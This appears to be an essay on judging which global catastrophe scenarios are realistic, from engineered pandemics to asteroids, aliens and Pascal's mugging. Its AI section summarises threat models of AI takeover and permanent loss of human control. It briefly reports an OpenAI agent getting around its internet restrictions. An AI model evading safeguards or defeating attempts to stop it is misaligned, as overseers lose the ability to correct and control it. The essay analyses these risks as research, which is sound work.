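In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They thought such bacteria would probably escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They based this prediction on known biology, and no such organism existed at the time, so their warning is better evidence that the scenario meets the physics condition than that it meets the trend condition.

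Similarly, Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered disease.

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this by itself. For engineered diseases, he cites one judgement that the likelihood of extinction is "extremely low" and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that it is as high as one in 30 over the coming century. These estimates differ so widely that nobody seems to have much evidence about the last steps to extinction. An engineered pandemic therefore clearly passes the test as a global catastrophe, but only provisionally as a cause of extinction.

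### Loss of control over AI

In this scenario, an AI system acts against human interests and people can't correct or stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts such disasters by the system's capability. The stages begin with existing specialised programs, continue to an AI that has taken over the world, which the paper dates to about 2100, and end with one that spreads through the galaxy. The dates come partly from a 2017 survey, which is too old to settle when the early stages will arrive. But on any reasonable estimate, the galactic stage comes too late to meet the trend condition.

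Evidence from 2026 supports some of the early steps. AI systems have worked independently for long stretches in METR's tests, and an OpenAI agent got around one particular safeguard, its internet restrictions. The scenario also requires a system that can defeat every attempt to stop it and cause worldwide harm. Those steps are extrapolations from trends that are steep but only a few years old.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from the first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. In simplified form, their chain for a sudden disaster is:

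1. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. Survivors cannot preserve or rebuild enough to recover.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Evidence for one step of a scenario is not evidence for the next. For example, researchers have shown in models that failures can cascade between networks that depend on each other, such as electricity and communications. This supports the third step if real infrastructure has the same dependencies, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible.

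Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it leads to a permanent loss. Let C be a catastrophe for civilisation in which AI plays a part. Let E be a permanent outcome, which could be extinction, an irreversible collapse or the permanent loss of human influence over the future. If Q is the probability of avoiding E when C happens, then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

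The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 5%, Q is 98% and the last term is 0.5%. The catastrophe then contributes 0.1 percentage points to a total of 0.6%, so studying only sudden disasters would miss most of the danger.

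The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate any of these quantities. Its requirement of separate evidence is still useful and applies to other scenarios. For nuclear war, history has shown that the bombs destroy cities, but the prediction of a worldwide famine rests on disputed models. According to the Cambridge review, even a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### Nanotechnology and the probe to the Earth's core

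Self-replicating nanotechnology is the hardest case to decide. It fails if continuing a trend means constant growth, but might pass if continuing a trend includes continued invention. Freitas's calculation of a limit on the machines' speed isn't evidence that anyone could build them by 2100.

The trend condition is best left undecided. A working machine that could copy itself from ordinary materials, even a slow and fragile one, would be strong evidence for a pass. A long period of well-funded research that produced no such machine would be evidence against a pass.

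Turchin calls the probe to the Earth's core "theoretically feasible, but practically impossible", so by his assessment it passes the physics condition but fails the trend condition.

### Stagnation and collapse

Taken literally, the condition that current trends continue excludes technological stagnation, even though stagnation needs no invention and breaks no physical law. Stagnation is also a plausible danger. The rising cost of chip factories could end one important trend. The Cambridge review notes that, according to a growing body of research, the world's population will peak and start to fall this century, which could leave fewer researchers.

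The remedy is to treat the trend condition as an upper limit. A scenario may use any technology that continued trends would deliver by 2100, but it may use less. Stagnation then passes, and so does a collapse in which people lose technology they already had.

It is harder to say whether either would be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if people permanently lose the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilisation. They point out that failing to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. If a decline began in 2050 and continued through 2100, the scenario would have happened within the period, but nobody could yet know whether the loss was permanent.

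A list of catastrophe scenarios can also count the same disaster twice. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) reports a list of twelve risks that includes global system collapse as a separate entry from nuclear war and extreme climate change. But the same article describes the collapse of civilisation as a possible result of climate change.

A separate entry makes sense if the cause is how parts of civilisation depend on one another. The review cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed. A disturbance too small to count as a catastrophe by itself could then start one, and a list of individual hazards might omit it.

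### Aliens, simulations and gods

An alien attack breaks no known law of physics if the attackers travel more slowly than light. Suppose they detected radio signals that left Earth in 1935 and set out at once at a tenth of the speed of light. If they live d light years away, the signals take d years to reach them and the journey takes another 10d years. To arrive by 2100, they must cover both stages, 11d years in total, within 165 years, so they must live within 15 light years of Earth. Only a few dozen stars are that close. Aliens who set out earlier for some other reason could come from farther away.

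The trend condition works badly for a scenario in which aliens reach Earth, because aliens could have started developing technology millions of years before us. Read literally, the condition excludes the scenario because human trends are not on course to deliver interstellar travel by 2100. The stronger reason to set it aside is that nobody has evidence of any aliens. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a 1978 passage in which Carl Sagan discusses this absence. Some scientists inferred from it that advanced civilisations are very rare or always destroy themselves, but Sagan thought this conclusion premature.

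If our universe is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could presumably shut it down. No known law forbids this, because the laws that physicists discover would describe only what happens inside the simulation. For the same reason, physicists have no mechanism to study, and nobody can calculate when a shutdown might come. The scenario meets the weakest version of the physics condition but not the version that requires a known mechanism.

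Trends in human computing don't help us assess the scenario either, because the computer running the simulation would be outside our universe. It is therefore best to reject the scenario provisionally and reconsider it if we find evidence that the universe is a simulation.

Supernatural destruction fails the physics condition because its cause is not physical. Because it needs no technology, it meets the trend condition, which most failing scenarios do not. Willis and colleagues give examples from several religions, including Hindu texts in which the universe passes through cycles of creation and destruction, and the Yoruba belief that the supreme deity periodically withdraws the energy that sustains the world.

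Some of these stories describe physical events that an analyst could test separately. A flood that covered Mount Everest, for example, would need more than three times as much water as the oceans now hold. A believer could answer that a god can create water. The analyst cannot use the criterion to refute that belief, because applying it means assuming that physical law has no exceptions.

### Comparison with two recent assessments

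Neither the Cambridge review nor the RAND assessment used the criterion. The review covers causes of extinction described as plausible in the academic literature. To meet the requirements of a law that Congress passed in 2022, RAND covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The table compares what each covers with the overall verdicts.

| Scenario | Verdict | *Extinction of the human species* | Willis and colleagues |
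|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Passes | Included | Included |
| Engineered pandemic | Passes | Included | Included |
| Loss of control over AI | Passes provisionally | Included | Included |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Passes | Included | Included |
| Stagnation or collapse | Passes, with an upper limit on technology | Collapse only, mainly as a result of other disasters | Not a separate hazard |
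| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Undecided | A brief mention of the underlying technology | Not included |
| Hostile aliens | Fails | Not included | Not included |
| Shutdown of a simulation | Fails | Not included | Not included |
| Supernatural destruction | Fails | Not included | Historical background only |

Nanotechnology is missing from RAND's hazards because Willis and colleagues chose to concentrate on AI and synthetic biology, although the law refers to "emerging technologies" in general. They also looked only 30 years ahead, which excludes a machine that might arrive in 2080, though the criterion's longer period would include it. The Cambridge review mentions atomically precise manufacturing in passing, as a technology that people have worried about but not developed.

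The review omits stagnation because its subject is extinction, and people could live indefinitely in a stagnant world. It treats collapse mostly as something that other disasters cause or make worse. Willis and colleagues likewise treat threats to the stability of society, and interactions between hazards, as factors that change the risk from their six hazards.

Both assessments also include climate change, which is not on this list and raises separate problems about how to choose a worst case. The review adds accelerator disasters, which depend on unproven physics.

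The two assessments can differ on how bad a scenario would be even when both include it. RAND allows that the ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction, while Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks direct extinction is unlikely. This disagreement doesn't affect whether nuclear war passes the test, because the test doesn't depend on severity.

The agreement at the top of the table only weakly supports the criterion. RAND's team reviewed published research, so the two assessments draw partly on the same work. Congress did not ask about aliens or simulations, so their absence from the assessments has nothing to do with the criterion.

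The assessments are more useful for showing which scenarios pass on little evidence. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. Yet RAND found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for judging the likelihood or consequences of AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies that don't exist yet.

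### Dangers that nobody has described

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes by small groups, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them. In his main thought experiment, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. In reality, the first ones took a project that cost more than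 $20 billion in 2023 prices.

Like the trend condition, the hypothesis assumes that technology continues to develop. But a black ball has no stated mechanism to check, and neither does the "something unforeseen" on Bostrom's list of possible causes of extinction.

Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute for this test. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about naval weapons, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks Leahy's doubt was natural, because to anyone who doesn't know a good deal of physics, it seems absurd that bringing two small lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

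Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Fire is almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that would sweep across the planet. Until then, the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger. A danger can therefore depend on local facts, such as what the ground is made of, as well as on the laws of physics.

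In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating invention as a random draw from an urn. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, identify the catastrophic ones (the "black balls") and avoid developing them. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must develop before each new invention.

Ćirković compares the map of technology to a car mechanic's knowledge. A mechanic can find a fault by knowing what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, without knowing every part in detail. Ćirković argues that technology can always be mapped this way because each branch grows through steps of development and testing, usually from closely related technologies. Researchers could extend the map with Drexler's exploratory engineering. They could also combine expert surveys, patent records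 and simulations to rank possible technologies, as others have done for the aerospace industry.

A critic might say that the problem is too complex, and that an unpredicted technology probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. Some of the worst dangers might also work through society, for example by distorting public debate, which would make them even harder to model. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. He cites Auguste Comte, who said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. He concedes that this doesn't prove the map is possible, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

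The concession is important because a few false claims of impossibility are not evidence about this one. A map drawn in 1914 could not have shown how to build an atomic bomb, since physicists had not yet discovered fission. Mapping is more promising where scientists know the physics and lack only the engineering. For self-replicating nanotechnology, a map might show which inventions have to come first, and analysts could then check whether any was on course to arrive by 2100.

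A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Turchin and Denkenberger left some items off their list of possible AI disasters to avoid giving terrorists ideas. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies. A secret map would avoid this problem, but outside experts could not correct its mistakes.

Ćirković's second proposal is to reduce the number of people who would want to use a black ball. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional character cannot show how common such people are, so the proposal still needs evidence about real attackers.

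## Why a realistic scenario need not be probable

A supereruption and a 3 km asteroid impact both pass the criterion, but at the rates Willis and colleagues give, the supereruption is nearly 700 times as likely to happen by 2100. A government that split its money equally between them because both are realistic would ignore that difference. The criterion sorts scenarios into only two groups, and most decisions require finer distinctions.

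How much someone needs to know beyond whether a scenario is realistic depends on the decision. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes three uses of probability estimates. An insurer, or anyone weighing costs against benefits, needs an accurate number. Someone choosing which danger to work on first needs to know only which is more likely. Groups that want to cooperate may need even less, such as an upper limit that they all accept. A list of realistic scenarios meets none of these needs, because a scenario that passes the test of realism can have almost any probability.

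### Steps and routes

A story about the future usually needs several things to happen in turn. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Every step is likely, but the story isn't. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

The probability of each step has to be estimated given that all the earlier steps have happened, because the steps of a disaster often depend on each other. A power cut that lasts for weeks is rare, and so is the failure of a whole telephone network. But once the power has been off for weeks, the telephones will probably fail too. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these two rare events would make the combination look much less likely than it is. Splitting a sound scenario into enough steps and attaching a modest doubt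 to each can also make it look absurd.

People tend to mistakenly find a story more likely as it gains detail. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found this error, the conjunction fallacy, even among professional forecasters. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

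An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because any future that contains both contains a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, those asked about the suspension alone can't have taken it to mean "suspension without an invasion". It also means that no individual forecaster contradicted himself, and the error appears only when the groups are compared.

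Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded than how likely both events are. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when 245 students estimated the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

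A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and for half of the students it added that he did so to stop the employee talking to the police. Of these students, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with only 23% of the others. But naming one motive makes the event less probable, because Mr P. could also have killed out of revenge or in self-defence.

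This complicates the earlier advice that a scenario should explain why people would act as it describes. A motive makes a scenario worth analysing, but the probability of the act is usually what matters, whatever the motive. For example, a scenario may describe a cult releasing a virus, but a government or a lone biologist could release it too.

Estimating each condition separately reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. This fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and to 11% when they also gave their answers as numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. Someone assessing a catastrophe could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and count how many reach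 each step.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn of an error in the other direction. People who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose that five independent routes lead to the same catastrophe, and each has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

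or about 14%. A critic who proves that one of the routes is impossible lowers the total only to 11.5%. The critic has refuted a story, but most of the danger remains. If the routes tend to occur together, the total is lower, and it falls to 3% if they always do.

Scenarios can still be useful, as long as a convincing story isn't treated as a measure of probability. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, which is close to what the criterion requires of them.

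### Why failing does not mean zero

If a scenario fails the criterion, it may seem natural to give it a probability of zero. But a person who does that can never learn that she was wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

If a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero under Bayes' theorem whatever the evidence. Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid such zeros. Someone in 1914 who gave Wells's atomic bomb a probability of zero could not consistently have changed her mind when physicists discovered fission. If she had started at one in a trillion, evidence a thousand trillion times more likely if the bomb was possible than if it was not would have raised her probability to 99.9%.

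Cromwell's rule is also why the sceptic in Sandberg's example can't rule out the demon army completely. In *My adventures in demonology*, Sandberg considers several ways to stop the believers from pulling her estimate up to about 1%.

The sceptic could say that the believers are almost certainly wrong, but Sandberg thinks this is a bold claim about any common human belief. She could say that their evidence is about as likely whether or not demons exist, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind, but the believers will say the same about her evidence. Or she could blame their belief on faulty reasoning. Sandberg finds this a decent reply but weaker than it looks, because if she accuses them of misjudging evidence, she must admit that she could misjudge it too. He gives more weight to the lack of smaller incidents. If people could summon an army of demons, someone should by now have been filmed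 summoning a single demon.

One of Sandberg's readers, Emlyn O'Regan, suggested a reply that resembles the trend condition: if a danger does not depend on technology, the conditions for it have not changed, so there is no reason to expect it soon. Sandberg answers that methods of summoning might improve, perhaps with the help of computers. He is partly joking, but a long safe history is reassuring only if the conditions have stayed the same.

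The jump to 1% also depends on how the sceptic combines the two views. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the believers have decisive evidence, then 1% is roughly the right answer. If she instead averages the logarithms of the odds, starting at one in a trillion and giving a 1% weight to believers who are 99% sure, her estimate rises only to about 1.4 in a trillion. The example is therefore less general than it seems, although it would be wrong to choose this method just because its answer is comfortable.

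The believers should also shift their view slightly towards the sceptic's. Sandberg points out that they would then have to worry about nuclear war, AI and particle physics, which they might otherwise have expected God to keep in check.

### Thresholds for ignoring a risk

If no scenario has a probability of exactly zero, we can still shorten the list by ignoring those below some small probability. Risk managers call a risk below that threshold *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

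Sandberg considers two thresholds below which a risk of extinction might be negligible. The first is one in 10 billion, because a smaller risk of killing everyone alive amounts to less than one expected death. He objects that a chemist would want a better reason than that before risking her own life in an experiment, and here everyone on Earth bears the same risk. For the second threshold, he also counts future people. Bostrom has argued that extinction could prevent more than 10⁴⁶ future lives, so by the same reasoning only a risk below 10⁻⁴⁶ would be negligible.

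A risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ would be far too small to matter under the first threshold but would demand a detailed investigation under the second. The second threshold, 10⁻⁴⁶, is also impossible to apply in practice, because any safety argument is vastly more likely than that to contain a flaw. Yet Sandberg finds at least one risk far below it, the chance that everyone alive will happen to die of natural causes within a year, which he puts at around 10 to the power of minus 720 billion.

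The philosopher Martin Peterson argues against any line below which risks can be ignored. As Sandberg summarises him, the line fails whether it is a fixed low probability, a rule about harms that nobody could ascertain, or the level of natural risk, and it will always be vague. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, reports the objections that background risk varies by place and period and that people don't always ignore it. For extinction, the natural level would also allow a lot of risk. Based on the record of the human genus, the natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, but a new machine that added that much risk would cause more than 9,000 expected deaths a year.

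Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. In Smith's example, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. A homeowner wants to drill a hole and ignores any risk below one in 15,000. The risk of releasing blue asbestos is one in 20,000, and the risk for brown is the same, so he ignores both. But the risk of releasing asbestos of either kind is one in 10,000, which he should not ignore. Likewise, someone with a threshold of 5% could dismiss all five of the 3% routes to catastrophe described above, although their combined risk is 14%.

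Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a probability threshold for ignoring risks. They argue that either people who followed such a threshold would ignore risks they shouldn't, even the certain death of a person, or people with limited time and information could not use it.

Another idea is to require less evidence when the possible damage is greater. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the parties often disagree about how grave the damage is. The extinction of a salmon species is severe to an environmental regulator but not to a construction company. This problem is smaller for human extinction, which nearly everyone would count as severe. But lowering the standard of evidence also admits more of the far-fetched risks that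 the threshold was meant to exclude.

Sandberg's remedy is to rank risks by their current estimated probability and work down from the most probable. Demons would come up fairly early, because so many people believe in them, but he expects analysts could dismiss them quickly. In most religions the end of the world is a divine drama that no curious human can set off, so the believers whose views raised the estimate don't support this scenario.

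Ranking still leaves many small, strange risks. Their probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from people with very different views. For these risks, Sandberg recommends his method of reasoning backwards from the outcome.

Suppose the outcome is a worldwide famine caused by too little sunlight. Something has to block the light over most of the world's farmland for long enough to ruin harvests. It might be soot from burning cities, volcanic particles, dust from an asteroid impact or Freitas's floating machines. An analyst can then estimate how much material each cause would have to supply, and reject every story in which the cause supplies too little, including those nobody has told yet. Sandberg admits that this won't work for risks so peculiar that they share nothing with any others.

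### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The tail of strange risks would matter less if decisions depended only on probability. In standard decision theory, they depend on probability multiplied by value. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O|A) · u(O)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome O, and u(O) measures how good or bad that outcome is. An outcome with a tiny probability can therefore dominate the sum if its value is extreme enough.

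Philosophers call the resulting problem Pascal's mugging. In Smith's version, a stranger demands a man's wallet and says that if he refuses, he will order a nuclear strike that kills billions. The man doesn't believe him, but gives the threat a probability of one in a billion. If the strike would kill 5 billion people, refusing results in five expected deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet. So according to the theory, he should hand over the wallet. If he lowers the probability to one in a trillion, the mugger can name a worse disaster. In Bostrom's original version, the mugger offers an enormous reward instead, with the same effect.

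If future generations count, a catastrophe can have a huge expected loss even when it is extremely improbable. If extinction would prevent 10⁴⁶ lives, even a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives an expected loss of a million lives. Preventing almost any imagined end of the world could then take priority over an ordinary good cause.

A probability threshold would let the man keep his wallet, but Smith gives a second reason to reject one. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a slight chance of killing someone on the way. They wouldn't get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is safer than the drive, so a threshold that lets us ignore the risk of driving must also let us ignore the risk of the lottery.

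Smith's alternative is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, meaning that something would have to go wrong to cause them. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing the fatal lottery ticket would not, because it is as normal a result as any other. Lundgren and Stefánsson have since objected to this theory, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends it and outlines possible changes. The rule might be dangerous for global catastrophes, because an accidental nuclear war would also require something to go badly wrong, and that is no reason to ignore it.

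Like Smith's filter, the criterion doesn't start from a probability, but it doesn't rule out his mugger's threat. Nuclear weapons exist, so the threatened strike is a realistic scenario, and the threat is incredible only because the stranger is so unlikely to control an arsenal. The criterion does rule out a mugger's threat to send demons, or to use a weapon that nobody could build by 2100. Its main advantage is that it rules out these threats for reasons unrelated to the number of victims. The mugger can raise that number just by saying so, but he can't change the laws of physics or the state of technology that way.

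The physics condition also avoids the asbestos problem. If physics forbids two scenarios, it also forbids "one or the other", so nobody can change the verdict by splitting or combining scenarios. The trend condition has this advantage only when the verdict is clear. Suppose fifty possible technologies could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 2% chance of arriving by 2100. An analyst would probably judge that every one of them fails the trend condition, yet there is a 64% chance that at least one will arrive.

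The trend condition is also the more arbitrary of the two, since its end date is a convention. Neither condition ranks scenarios by probability. A technology with a 2% chance of arriving by 2100 would fail the test, while the 3 km asteroid passes with a chance of one in 135,000. The criterion is therefore a principled defence against Pascal's mugging only where it relies on physics, because the choice of date is mostly a matter of convenience. An analyst can use the criterion to decide what to examine first, but shouldn't assume that everything it rejects is less likely than everything it accepts.

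### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

For some realistic scenarios, researchers can start from past frequencies, as they do for eruptions and asteroids. Rowe and Beard describe how the same method can supply part of an estimate when the disaster itself has never happened. Hellman, for example, used historical data in 2008 to estimate how often crises like the Cuban missile crisis occur. The annual probability of a nuclear war that starts this way is roughly

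P(war) = P(crisis) × P(war|crisis)

History gives some evidence about the first factor, but the second is largely a judgement because no crisis of this kind has yet led to nuclear war.

Extinction adds another step for which there is no record. The available data may also understate the danger because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued, only survivors can observe it. An estimate can also change the risk. If people overestimate a danger, they may work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely.

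Most researchers in this field therefore treat probability as a degree of belief, which they update as evidence comes in, and many report a range. Rowe and Beard quote a study that gave a 90% confidence interval of 0.001% to 7% for the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the rate stayed constant from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one such war would be between 0.07% and 99.5%. Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is itself a reason to give the risk more attention. Policymakers may instead dismiss such a wide range as ignorance.

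Another method is to have many people make forecasts and discuss them. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as biological weapons, nuclear war and AI, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own category, then in mixed groups, and finally saw other groups' conclusions. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

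Clancy reports the final median forecasts for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Each figure is the probability that this happens by the end of the given year.

| Type of disease | Forecasters | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
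| Not genetically engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the annual risk from new biological technology. The specialists' forecasts implied a risk of death about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a risk of extinction about 140 times as high. Both groups could use records of past pandemics to judge the chance of another large one, but no comparable records exist for the last steps to extinction, which may be why they disagreed most about those steps.

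The difference can reverse a decision. Clancy asks whether speeding up science is good, since it brings better health and higher incomes but may also bring engineered viruses. In one version of his model, the specialists' forecasts make faster science a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a mistake only for someone who values the future enormously. Both groups agree that an engineered pandemic is possible, so the criterion can't settle whether to speed up science.

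The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions scored so far. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, so these results don't show which group to trust. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

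Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or another that assumed no change. This mildly supports using trends over a few years. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result provides little evidence about sudden breaks.

The Institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters in 2024, but the scores so far give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. The next questions resolve in 2030, and most of them also concern events far smaller than human extinction.

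## How governments and climate scientists choose worst cases

Officials and climate modellers have to decide which disasters to prepare for or simulate, even when forecasters disagree about the probabilities. British emergency planners write a "reasonable worst case" for each risk. American nuclear regulators used to ask what would happen in the "maximum credible accident". Climate scientists have argued for about ten years over how high greenhouse gas emissions can go in a scenario. Nobody designed these standards to assess human extinction, but people have used them to make decisions, so there is a record of where the standards went wrong.

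### The reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes an open version for emergency planners and businesses. The latest open version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case to prepare for. The *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the event, after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

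The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario for it. Older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has made public, required every department to make its scenarios challenging but plausible, and to base them on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. The shared standard was meant to keep officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

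Experts from industry, local government, charities and universities then challenge the scenario. An older document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists some of the groups that did this for the risks affecting the most departments. One checked natural hazards, another checked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear releases, and a third advised on the psychological effects of a disaster.

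Officials write the scenario before they score it. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, sets out the order: draft the scenario, estimate its likelihood, then its impact. The likelihood score therefore applies to an event as severe as the one described, and a milder version may be much more likely.

The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. The table shows the register's likelihood scale and what each score would imply by 2100 if the risk stayed constant from 2026.

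| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Chance by 2100, accident or natural hazard | Chance by 2100, malicious act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 3% | Below 7% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 3 to 14% | 7 to 31% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 14 to 53% | 31 to 85% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 53 to 99% | 85 to over 99% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 98% | Above 99% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which planners call "disease X", scores 4. In the reasonable worst case, half the population falls ill. If the rate stayed constant, a pandemic that severe would be more likely than not by 2100. Even a risk in the lowest band could have a several per cent chance of occurring by then, so a low five-year score is a poor reason to ignore a risk over the rest of the century.

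The 2026 guide gives no figure for "highly unlikely", and its lowest band has no lower limit. The older guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry left out risks less likely than one in 100,000. A 3 km asteroid meets the criterion, but its chance of hitting the Earth in any five years is about one in 2 million, far below that cut-off. A supereruption, at about one in 3,000, would be above it.

A scenario can also be missing from the register for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. The government doesn't publish some sensitive risks, and it chooses scenarios to represent a wider range of emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, says that the assessment doesn't aim to capture every risk. Planners can prepare for a loss of food or electricity without listing every disaster that might cause it. So being left out of the register is much weaker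 evidence that a scenario is unrealistic than failing the criterion is.

The 2017 register shows how a reasonable worst case can be too mild. Its worst case for an outbreak of a new infectious disease was several thousand people ill and up to 100 dead. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had considered deaths on that scale from pandemic influenza, for which the same register gave a figure of up to 750,000, but not from a new infectious disease. The public inquiry later criticised the government for relying too heavily on the influenza scenario.

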